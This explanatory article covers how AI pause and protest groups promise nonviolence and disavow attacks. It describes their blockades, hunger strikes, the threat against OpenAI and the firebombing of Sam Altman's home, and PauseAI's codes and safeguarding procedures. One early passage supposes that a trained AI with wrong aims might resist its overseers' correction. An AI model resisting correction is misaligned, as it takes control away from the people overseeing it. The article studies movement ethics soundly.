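# Nonviolence commitments and disavowals of violence in the AI safety and pause movements

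## The groups, their aims and what a promise of nonviolence is

Since 2023, a few groups have campaigned for a pause or a ban on the most advanced artificial intelligence. Their founders and many of their members think such AI could kill everyone. The groups have publicly promised not to use or encourage violence. Twice, after a person with some connection to them allegedly threatened or attacked an AI company or its chief executive, they issued statements rejecting the act.

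The fear is of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a trained system has the aims its makers wanted. A system with the wrong aims and more ability than its overseers might resist correction, and people might not get a second try. Michaël Trazzi, who organises protests in San Francisco, focused on AI that can automate AI research when he spoke to reporters in March 2026. He said such AI could improve itself and that this could end in human extinction, Futurism reported. Some of the field's most senior people share the worry. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to warn about the technology. Weeks later, according to UnHerd, the heads of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged that the extinction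 risk (the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people) was on a par with pandemics or nuclear war. Experts still disagree about how likely any such outcome is.

Outsiders ask about violence because people who are sure that a few companies are about to kill everyone might decide that hurting one executive is the lesser harm. Emile Torres, a prominent critic of the AI safety community, warned that nobody should be surprised if its members start to discuss "the use of force, military strikes, or targeted killings". Torres is also a prominent supporter of Stop AI, one of the protest groups, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, cautioned in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that it is easy to conflate people who want to destroy technology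 by force with people who want it regulated or paused. Not all violence over AI starts from a fear of extinction. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read "no data centers", according to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026).

### Who the groups are

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group wants to halt development of the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards exist. In the charter it adopted in March 2026, PauseAI Global (2026) denies being anti-technology or wanting a permanent stop. PauseAI began as a chat server and a few volunteers. Since February 2024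 it has also had a legal body, a Dutch foundation with charitable tax status and an unpaid board, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*.

PauseAI is small for a movement with global ambitions. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising post from about June 2026, chief executive Maxime Fournes and a colleague, da Rui, wrote that the organisation had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, had more than fifteen national groups, and was receiving about two hundred volunteer applications a month. Joseph Miller, who heads the British branch, put the cost of all its staff and activities at around £100,000 a year, which the global organisation had covered until then. Miller was looking for new donors because national chapters were becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money. Da Rui and Fournes warned that the global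 organisation's funds would run out in October 2026. It was still active the month after, when Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported that hundreds of people had joined its march through London to Downing Street.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, founded it after the pause letter of March 2023. On the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page, Elmore describes seeing an approach that nobody was trying. PauseAI US is an American charity with a small staff, and it reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers. Its long-term aim is an international treaty, though it expects most of its effect to come from making milder safety measures easier to pass.

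Accounts differ on how separate the two organisations are. Elmore, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, calls PauseAI US a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs, and da Rui and Fournes likewise tell donors that it has its own leadership and approach. Yet PauseAI's website lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters. When the fundraising post appeared on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one commenter replied that without a change of name, no disclaimer would stop the public from crediting or blaming each group for what the other does. That seems right, and it matters for promises of nonviolence because each organisation can bind and discipline only its own people, but a breach by either would damage both.

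Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before they launched Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to break the law in protest, and Elmore says she threw them out. A press release by Stop AI (2025) names a third cofounder, Derek Allen. Unlike PauseAI, which wants a pause, Stop AI wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, described in its press release as smarter-than-human AI. The group is also far more local, and its work centres on protests at the headquarters of AI companies in San Francisco, where police have arrested members for blocking doors at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By April 2026, it had five coleaders, and Kirchner and Reichstadter were no longer members.

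Stop the AI Race, the newest of the protest groups, is a coalition that appeared in San Francisco in 2026. Its single demand, according to its event page, is that every AI company's chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other laboratory does the same. Reports of its turnout vary. Futurism put the crowd at its march on 21 March 2026 at nearly 200, while Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, wrote of dozens outside Anthropic, where the march began. In September about two dozen people came to a rally outside a software conference, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. People from PauseAI and Stop AI took part in the March event, as did Reichstadter, months after Stop AI had removed him. Anyone can register for a march, so a person removed from one group may still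 protest alongside its members.

The remaining organisations work mainly through paid staff, publications and lobbying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was founded in 2000. Its cofounder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. ControlAI, a London group founded in 2023, campaigns against building superintelligence. Da Rui and Fournes class MIRI and ControlAI as policy organisations, which draft rules and brief politicians, while PauseAI tries to build the voter support that would make politicians listen. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, published the March 2023 letter in which more than a thousand technology leaders and experts asked companies to pause, and has since gathered signatures for a Statement on Superintelligence.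 PauseAI took its name from the letter, and Goldman reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. The groups are not a single camp, and Stop AI, for instance, has criticised Yudkowsky on social media.

### Commitments and disavowals

A nonviolence commitment is a public promise, made in advance, that a group or person will not use or encourage violence. On PauseAI's behalf, Da Rui and Fournes commit to nonviolence as "a hard principle". They say the group will publicly dissociate itself from anyone close to it who abandons nonviolence, and will refuse any alliance with them.

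A disavowal is a public statement, made after an act or threat of violence, that rejects the act and denies responsibility for it. A group may be sincerely horrified by an attack and still be wrong to deny that its own conduct contributed to it.

Neither of these is a legal duty. The law forbids arson and assault whether or not someone has promised to avoid them. A commitment can go further than the law, because much talk in favour of violence is legal, at least in the United States, and a group can forbid its members that talk. But no court will enforce a commitment. A group that breaks its word risks its allies, its donors and its reputation, and a member who breaks the group's rules risks expulsion. Nonviolent protest can also be illegal. Someone who sits down in front of OpenAI's doors and waits for the police has hurt nobody but may well have broken the law.

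Leaders who promise nonviolence are responsible for their own conduct and for the rules they apply to others. They are not predicting what every follower will do, and they cannot answer for it. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI announced that it would "peacefully protest" outside OpenAI's office and listed Kirchner as one of three press contacts. Four months later the group expelled him. Stop AI had not offered the press release as a prediction about Kirchner, and his later conduct does not show that the promise was insincere when the group made it.

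Much of the disagreement between the groups and their critics is about what it means to "encourage" violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter critical of the groups, told Goldman that Elmore is "never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom". By that account, Elmore has kept the promise if it is read narrowly. Weiss-Blatt reads it more broadly, and argues that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even without an explicit call to violence. The groups' promise rules out such calls but still allows them to tell people that extinction may be near. It is hard to see how they could promise to stop, since most of them exist to give that warning.

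An uninvolved party who condemns violence, such as a mayor condemning a firebombing, has nothing to deny. A disavowal comes from people whom others might plausibly hold responsible, so it usually includes a factual claim, such as that the suspect never joined or that the group had already removed him. Reporters can check that claim, but they have no comparable way to check whether the regret is real.

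### Degrees of affiliation

Whether such a claim is true depends on affiliation, meaning how close a person's ties to the group are. Suppose a group called Slow Down runs a chat server open to anyone. Anna joined it last year and has posted a few messages. Ben comes to the weekly call and hands out leaflets but has never signed anything. Carol has signed the code of conduct and runs a local branch. Dave helped found the group and speaks for it on television.

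If Anna attacks a laboratory, Slow Down can truthfully say that she was not a member. The most it could have done beforehand was close her account or, if she had written something alarming, call the police. If Dave does it, the same denial would be false because the group gave him his authority, and people will reasonably ask what his colleagues knew. Ben's case is less clear because he is not formally a member, but a newspaper may have a photograph of him holding the banner.

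PauseAI has people at every one of these distances. Outsiders can join its Discord server, which carries about 100 messages a day, and PauseAI lists this access among its values, under transparency. Da Rui and Fournes write that every member signs a code of conduct. PauseAI's charter distinguishes a Local Group, an informal gathering that needs approval before the website will list it, from a Chapter, a formally recognised unit with duties to the whole federation. Even members need not share the founders' main fear, which is extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia guessed in a LessWrong comment that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI.

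The two real cases fall near opposite ends of the scale. Kirchner was in the same position as Dave. Daniel Moreno-Gama, whom prosecutors accuse of the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted on PauseAI's server and Stop AI's public forum. Both groups say he was never a member.

### Main events

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a pause.
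- **May 2023:** Meindertsma founds PauseAI in Utrecht.
- **2024:** Kirchner and Reichstadter launch Stop AI.
- **November 2025:** Stop AI expels Kirchner, and OpenAI tells staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers report that he has threatened to murder people at its offices.
- **21 March 2026:** Stop the AI Race marches on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.
- **10 April 2026:** An attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco, and the authorities arrest Moreno-Gama, aged 20.
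- **8 July 2026:** Moreno-Gama, who has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and arson, appears in court, where a judge sets a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

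## Where the groups draw the line: lawful protest, civil disobedience and sabotage

PauseAI and Stop AI both promise nonviolence, but people who join a PauseAI protest also agree to obey the law. Stop AI's members promise only to remain nonviolent, and some come to protests expecting to be arrested. A few activists, mostly acting on their own behalf, have gone on hunger strike outside an AI company's offices, which endangers only the person fasting.

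Most of Stop AI's best-known protests are civil disobedience, meaning that members openly and nonviolently break a law in protest and accept arrest. They are also direct action, which is protest that obstructs its target, such as by blocking a door, instead of asking officials to act. The two do not always go together, since someone who sits down in the road outside a parliament may be committing civil disobedience without obstructing an AI company. Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disabling property or systems. It may endanger no one, as when someone cuts the power to an empty server room, or it may endanger people, as when someone burns down a server room with a guard inside.

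### How Stop AI split from PauseAI

Elmore says she threw Kirchner and Reichstadter out, but Morgan (2026) gives a gentler account of the split in an UnHerd profile of Reichstadter. Morgan writes that the two met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow, and that this led to a new group.

Both versions can be true, because a group may expel people who were already leaving. The difference matters a little, because Elmore chose to lose two unusually committed volunteers over a rule only if she threw them out. Neither version involves a quarrel about hurting anyone.

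PauseAI is cautious partly because outsiders often dismiss its concerns as crazy. It tells its members to be "extra careful to not look crazy" and to point out how many of them have technical backgrounds. Stop AI worries much less about appearances. In an undated proposal, it argues that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres, and adds that "our criminal records doesn't matter if we're all dead".

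Stop AI models itself on Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and company entrances. Stop AI credits those tactics with ending new oil and gas licences in Britain, but offers no evidence that the roadblocks caused the decision. The claim "very easily" is also hard to believe about companies whose engineers can work from home.

### The blockades and the trial

In October 2024, Stop AI announced that its members would sit down in front of the gate of OpenAI's office on Florida Street in San Francisco at noon on the 21st and peacefully barricade it. They expected the police to arrest them. Once released, they would block the gate again, and they would repeat this until a court held them in jail to await trial. At the trial they would plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. They thought that if they won, they might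 be free to keep blocking AI offices for as long as they liked.

One organiser had more modest hopes for the sit-in, describing it as a way to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention. The organiser stressed the word "peacefully" and wrote that the group refused to work with any activist who had "other plans". The organiser also named two colleagues, Reichstadter and Kirchner, as willing to face arrest repeatedly. Thirteen months later, Stop AI refused to work with Kirchner under the same policy.

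The blockade that ended in a conviction took place on 22 February 2025. It was a Saturday and OpenAI's offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors, and invited bystanders to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action" and locked a steel chain through the front door's handles. Then he and several others sat down in front of the door.

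The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* gives nearly the same facts with a different emphasis. OpenAI called 911. Police officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain.

Reichstadter, Kirchner and a third defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, readily admitted to KQED that they had obstructed OpenAI's business, and said they were going to trial for the publicity. Before the trial, in December 2025, Reichstadter announced on social media that he would keep protesting at OpenAI. He returned there in apparent breach of a judge's order to stay away, and was put in the county jail.

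Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years, was the first of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Altman to testify, but a court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known academics to warn about AI, did testify. In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Despite its name, the last offense under California law also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after the police have ordered them to leave.

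Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to Kaufmyn's lawyer, the judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. On the remaining counts, the court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and imposed fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. It also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail in August. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* introduced her as believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting the development of AI. Reichstadter had already spent time in the same jail, so "the first sentenced to jail" would be more accurate.

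People disagreed sharply about how dangerous the conduct was. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict rejected the notion that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Yet her office's account of the day mentioned no injury, and no damage except to the protesters' own chain. Markus Holdo, who has written a book in defence of disruptive protest, reports in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026) that Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, thought the trial farcical because a 69-year-old woman was going to jail for a nonviolent protest while the heads of AI companies were not. Holdo also reports that many people feel Kaufmyn did what every citizen should be doing.

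The blockade was nonviolent by any ordinary standard, but it was a crime, and the defendants had intended it to be one. Outside City Hall on the day the verdict was announced, Kaufmyn told reporters that Stop AI was turning its attention from company executives to the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

Any retreat from direct action was brief. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that at least four, including Reichstadter, were arrested for blocking the front doors. Students had used a similar tactic in Washington that August, when 13 of them occupied OpenAI's office for two hours before being removed, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins,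 2026).

### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters and began a hunger strike, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he wanted the company to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. On the first day, he asked Amodei for a meeting in a letter he left with the lobby's security guard.

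Days later, Michaël Trazzi began his own fast outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if its competitors did the same, much as Stop the AI Race now asks of every AI company. He stopped within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to end the fast. Sheremet continued for a while and discussed strategy and nutrition with Reichstadter by video call. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days without a response from Amodei, and told Gazetteer SF that his "body was beginning to shut down".

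It is not clear that any group was responsible for the fast. Morgan writes that Reichstadter had left Stop AI that August amid internal disputes, which would mean he was acting on his own. But Gazetteer SF has described him as a member of Stop AI and was still calling him an affiliate in 2026. Reporters are likely to keep linking a cofounder to his group whether or not he is still a member.

In November 2026, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. His main complaint was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Callender also wants Anthropic to stop training and developing AI altogether, and to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Several others joined him in skipping a Thanksgiving meal.

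Callender says he will end his hunger strike if any one of eight conditions is met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One condition asks only for a warning that "AI might kill everyone", so the strike is easier to end than the list suggests. It reached its tenth day on 2 December.

Callender has been open about how his hunger strike is meant to put pressure on Anthropic. He said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go for 40 days or more, and he has talked of targeting OpenAI next, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Reichstadter's body was failing after 30 days without food.

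A hunger striker doesn't attack anyone or obstruct anything, but the tactic works partly by making a company afraid that someone will die outside its offices and that the public will blame it. This is a kind of coercion, and one can dislike it for that reason without calling it violence. The striker has chosen the risk and can end the strike, as Trazzi did.

### Testing the word on hard cases

The groups' promises differ most over acts that hurt nobody. The table shows how six such acts are treated under PauseAI's rules for protesters, which forbid aggression and require people to obey the law, and under Stop AI's proposal.

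| Act | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining a door shut | Forbidden if it breaks the law, as it did at OpenAI | Not mentioned, but barricading entrances is endorsed and members have used chains |
| Blocking staff | Forbidden if it breaks the law | Endorsed, as a barricade at the entrance |
| Defacing a building | Forbidden as unlawful | Unsaid |
| Disabling equipment without endangering anyone | Forbidden as unlawful | Unsaid |
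| Shouting at employees | Forbidden if it amounts to verbal aggression or offensive language | Unsaid |
| Hunger strike | Nothing in the pledges on violence, respect or the law rules it out | Unsaid |

PauseAI's position is easier to apply because its members can ask whether using a padlock is legal without having to settle whether it is violent. Its rule about speech is also much broader than the ordinary meaning of nonviolence. In PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, participants pledge to avoid "any form of physical or verbal aggression", not to provoke it in others, and to treat everyone with respect, including the police and passers-by. This rules out following an engineer down the street and yelling that he is a murderer, even where that is legal, though chanting at an office building would probably be acceptable.

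Stop AI's proposal has no comparable rule about speech, and its endorsement of barricades leaves practical questions open. If an employee tries to climb over people sitting in a doorway, they can let him through, which makes the blockade mostly symbolic, or hold him back, which is a use of force. Chaining a door shut adds a safety risk, because people can move out of the way in a fire but a padlock stays shut until someone finds the key. The danger was presumably small on a Saturday with the offices closed, but it might not be on a weekday.

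Stop AI promises in the proposal that "We will never turn violent" and that, if someone does do something violent, "we will condemn them". The proposal does not mention sabotage, vandalism or damage to property. This omission matters because people in the movement have explicitly raised sabotage as a possible tactic. Soon after the pause letter of March 2023, one advocate of direct action listed possible tactics, taken mostly from the British climate movement. The list began with picketing, went on to include roadblocks, the occupation of AI offices and "performative vandalism", and ended with sabotage of AI computing infrastructure.

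Second-hand evidence suggests that Stop AI's policy is stricter than its proposal. *You can't trust violence*, an April 2026 LessWrong post by someone who had phoned AI companies' security teams to warn them about Kirchner, states that Stop AI counts violence against property as violence. The author only assumes the same of PauseAI, and adds that the point is moot because PauseAI rejects all illegal activities. If the author is right about Stop AI, smashing a company's servers would break the group's promise, but a new recruit, a judge or a reporter could not learn that from the proposal.

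*You can't trust violence* concedes that it is useful to reserve "violence" for attacks on people, since English has no other word for them. It still prefers the broader sense, which includes attacks on property, because many people already use the word that way and a movement that the public sees as violent will not repair the damage by arguing about definitions. Attacks on property can also escalate, because owners may use force to defend what is theirs, and someone who sets fire to a building can rarely be certain that it is empty.

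Those are good reasons to reject arson, but they are weaker against quieter kinds of sabotage. The same author thinks violence has to involve force, and so would not count graffiti. By that test, someone who logs in to a data centre and shuts down its cooling, or deletes a company's files, may not have been violent either, even though they could do far more damage than graffiti does. A group that wants to exclude such acts would do better to name them.

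Defacement is a realistic possibility for Stop AI. Members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring it on its internal culture, and in the summer of 2025 two Extinction Rebellion activists sprayed chalk messages on the windows of Meta's New York offices, according to Morgan. Chalk washes off, and few people would call spraying it violent. Stop AI's proposal does not make clear whether its own members may do the same.

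Stop AI also demands that governments destroy every existing general-purpose AI model. A supporter who accepts that demand might wonder why activists shouldn't destroy the models themselves. The group's published position is that it will do everything possible "short of violence", which rules out deleting models only if deletion counts as violence.

PauseAI's rules also have a gap, though a smaller one. Its pledge binds people as participants in a PauseAI protest, and its general *Code of Conduct* covers the group's events, online platforms and forums. A member who disabled equipment alone at night would be committing a crime but would not obviously be breaking the pledge or the code. PauseAI's leaders could invoke their promise to dissociate themselves from anyone who abandons nonviolence, but they would first have to decide whether sabotage is violence.

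### The argument over stronger tactics

Many people who fear extinction from AI have been reluctant to block doors, and the risk of jail is only one reason. One critic objected to the 2023 list of tactics by citing the unilateralist's curse. If ninety-five out of a hundred people conclude that blockading OpenAI would do more harm than good, the other five can still go ahead, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. The critic feared that a blockade would turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work, polarise the public and make the whole field look crazy. The suggested remedy was to consult more widely before acting.

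Others think the time for consulting is over. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, spoke at Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. He said AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take direct action immediately, according to Gazetteer SF. A gun to the head is the standard case in which people may fight back by force, but Krueger asked for nonviolent action.

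The argument was still going on in December 2026. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. The blockade at Anthropic two weeks earlier fits that description. More than 100 people came, and by mid-afternoon the police had handcuffed at least four and most of the crowd had gone home. Perhaps the rest doubted that blocking a lobby would slow Anthropic down, or worried about their jobs and children. Either reason would explain the gap without supposing they were insincere about the danger.

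The majority has little power to enforce its preference, because four people can block a door, or one can go on hunger strike, without anyone's permission. PauseAI can refuse to let people do this in its name, as it did with Kirchner and Reichstadter, but the two then started Stop AI.

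## Written rules and how they are enforced

PauseAI had a code of conduct for protesters before Stop AI existed. Its list of protests from early 2024, on which the next event was a demonstration at OpenAI on 12 February, already had a heading for a code of conduct. Sam Kirchner, then organising under the name No AGI, worked with PauseAI US on that demonstration, according to a November 2025 PauseAI US statement. A LessWrong post reprinted the statement alongside WIRED's report of the threat to OpenAI. The current code has no revision date, so outsiders can't tell whether Kirchner protested under the same wording.

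### What protesters promise

People who join a protest under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* make eight pledges. They cover nonviolence, respect, safety, inclusivity, solidarity with the movement, compliance with the law, personal responsibility for the movement's values, and what PauseAI calls "action over doom".

Because the nonviolence pledge also forbids provoking others, a protester who goads a security guard into shoving him has broken it, even if he never raised a hand. PauseAI justifies the pledge on grounds of reputation, saying that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message and jeopardize our cause". Its guide to organising a protest gives a similar reason, telling people not to get violent because "we need to be the good guys here" and some of the public already think the group is crazy. Perhaps PauseAI thought it too obvious to add that hitting people is wrong.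 But the pledge does not explain why a member should reject a secret act of violence that he is convinced would help the cause.

Protesters also promise to report threatening behaviour immediately to the organisers or the police, and to report any other breach of the code. Someone who hears a fellow marcher talk about bringing a weapon next time would break this promise by keeping quiet. The promise conflicts slightly with the solidarity pledge to avoid actions that may harm the movement's reputation, since calling the police on a fellow protester might do that. PauseAI does not rank the two pledges, but it explicitly mentions the police in the safety pledge, which suggests that it would want protesters to call them.

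Under PauseAI's pledge on the law, protesters follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. The exception is reasonable because police orders are not always lawful, but each protester has to judge on the spot whether it applies. It would not have applied at Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI in February 2025, where a PauseAI protester would have had to move to the sidewalk when the police asked.

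"Action over doom" commits people to constructive dialogue and practical solutions, which PauseAI thinks will create a more hopeful atmosphere and attract others. Of the eight pledges, it comes closest to addressing Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers, but it still falls well short. A protester could hold a sign predicting everyone's death and still keep the pledge, as long as they also proposed a practical solution such as a treaty.

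### What happens after a report

The protesters' code lists no penalties. PauseAI sets those out in its general Code of Conduct and its Safeguarding Protocol, which apply to protests, other events and online spaces.

Most of PauseAI's general code is about making newcomers feel safe. It deals with prejudice, ridicule, sexual harassment and alcohol. The word "violence" does not appear in it, but it bans deliberate intimidation, unwanted physical contact and threats, including threats made by sharing someone's private information. The ban on threats isn't limited to threats against members, so it would also cover a threat against an AI executive.

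Reports go to a Designated Safeguarding Contact, a named person who decides what to do about them. Under PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol*, the contact acknowledges the report, assesses whether anyone is in immediate danger, decides whether to involve the police, and keeps a confidential record of what they did and why. The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are:

- an informal conversation or reminder
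- a formal warning
- an agreement or conditions about future behaviour
- removal from an event
- temporary suspension from community spaces
- a permanent ban from all PauseAI spaces
- referral to the authorities, where appropriate

The contact chooses a response based on how serious the case is, and can go straight to a ban. While still assessing a report, the contact can also order two people to stay apart, bar someone from certain channels, or suspend someone. PauseAI stresses that these interim measures are not findings of fault.

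PauseAI may share or act on what people report without their consent if there is a risk of serious harm, unlawful conduct, a risk to a minor or a risk to the wider community. For example, if a volunteer confides that her flatmate talks about burning down a laboratory, PauseAI can pass this on even if she objects. The protocol includes a sentence for local leaders to carry on a card, so that they don't promise more confidentiality than they can give.

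It is less clear when PauseAI must go to the police. The protocol states only that the contact "may" do so where the law requires it or where there is a risk of serious harm. It also sets no firm deadline, promising only to acknowledge reports promptly, while PauseAI's *Sexual Harassment Policy* promises a follow-up within three working days. This matters less in an emergency, because PauseAI tells members to call the emergency services before contacting anyone in the organization.

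A more serious gap affects complaints about the safeguarding contact or senior leaders. The general code and the protocol both direct these to an outside adviser or board contact whose name is still "to be confirmed", although both also require an independent route to be available at all times. PauseAI therefore does not meet its own standard, at least on paper. The missing name would matter most in a case like Kirchner's, where the person who turned violent had helped to found the group and his colleagues had to decide whether to report him.

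The safeguarding contact is supposed to review the protocol every year and after any significant incident. Since neither document has a revision date, outsiders can't tell whether the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 led to a review.

PauseAI's rules also don't explicitly address praise for violence committed by others. A member who calls an attacker a hero has not threatened anyone, or demeaned anyone on the grounds that the code lists, such as race or religion. At a protest, the solidarity pledge would probably cover the remark. On PauseAI's chat server, moderators could fall back on the rules of Discord, which hosts it. Discord's *Violence and Graphic Content Policy Explainer* tells users not to incite, glorify or celebrate violence against people. But a local group that uses another app could not rely on those rules.

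In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired the podcast host John Sherman as director of public engagement. It soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks, Transformer reported. PauseAI could add one sentence to its code setting the same standard for talk of violence.

### An ambiguous post

Suppose Tom has joined PauseAI's Discord server but has never come to an event. He writes there, "Petitions are a joke. Somebody has to act while there's still time."

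A member who calls for action may be planning a march. PauseAI's own statement of values tells members not to settle for the comfort of talking and adds, "We need to act," so the word "act" alone is a poor warning sign of violence. PauseAI's moderators faced this problem when they had to judge an ambiguous message from the man later accused of attacking Altman's home, and they gave him a warning.

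A moderator makes the first decision about Tom. Moderators must pass safeguarding concerns on to the safeguarding contact, and under the protocol people need not be certain before raising one. But the protocol's list of typical concerns is mostly about members who are being harmed, harassed or isolated, and it doesn't include planning to hurt an outsider. A moderator might reasonably wonder whether Tom's post counts as a safeguarding concern. If another member notices the post first, the moderator should direct that member to the safeguarding email address.

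Moderators also have a lot to read. At about 100 messages a day, the server would receive about 73,000 in two years. The suspect in the Altman case posted 34 messages over roughly that period, or about one in every 2,000.

If the moderator passes the post on, the safeguarding contact can suspend Tom while looking into it, or ask him what he meant. If he says he was thinking of a sit-in at his MP's office, the contact might remind him that PauseAI keeps to the law and take no further action. If he refuses to explain, the contact could easily justify a formal warning or a longer suspension. If he responds by posting an executive's home address, he has probably made a threat as the code defines it, and the contact should ban him and call the police.

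Tom may also be frightened rather than dangerous. The protocol lists distress and sudden changes in behaviour as reasons for concern, and it allows the contact to refer people to crisis lines and other outside help. Such a referral may be the most useful part of the procedure for someone like Tom, because nobody first has to establish that he broke a rule.

Banning a user stops them from posting, but it also stops PauseAI from seeing what they write next. It may destroy evidence too, since moderators normally delete a banned user's messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting the suspect's messages before colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI's protocol requires a written record of each report and prompt removal of dangerous content, but it does not require moderators to save the original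 posts first, a gap PauseAI could easily fix.

The ban might not keep Tom out of other chat groups either. It formally covers every space that PauseAI manages. However, PauseAI's guide for local organisers advises them to set up a group on WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal with a shareable invite link, and does not mention the code of conduct. National groups typically run their own communities, according to PauseAI's description of its structure. If Tom used one of those links the next day, the local organiser could remove him only after learning that he had been banned.

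PauseAI's rules also don't cover what members do outside its spaces, whereas Discord does act on what its users do off its platform. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Discord banned the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, for "off-platform behavior" after the April attack. PauseAI banned him from its server as well, although the attack had not taken place in a PauseAI space. Its leaders evidently don't feel limited to the exact wording of their code, which is sensible, but he was already in custody by then.

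### Checking people and placards beforehand

According to PauseAI US's November 2025 statement, its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site when planning protests, and they assign a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear.

They also inspect signs and turn away some with words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence even by accident. They ban figurative language that someone could take as a threat. These rules are much stricter than the global group's guide, which advises against swearing on signs because the media often won't publish it. Krueger's remark about a gun to everyone's head accuses AI companies of violence and doesn't threaten anyone, but a placard with a gun on it would presumably still be rejected.

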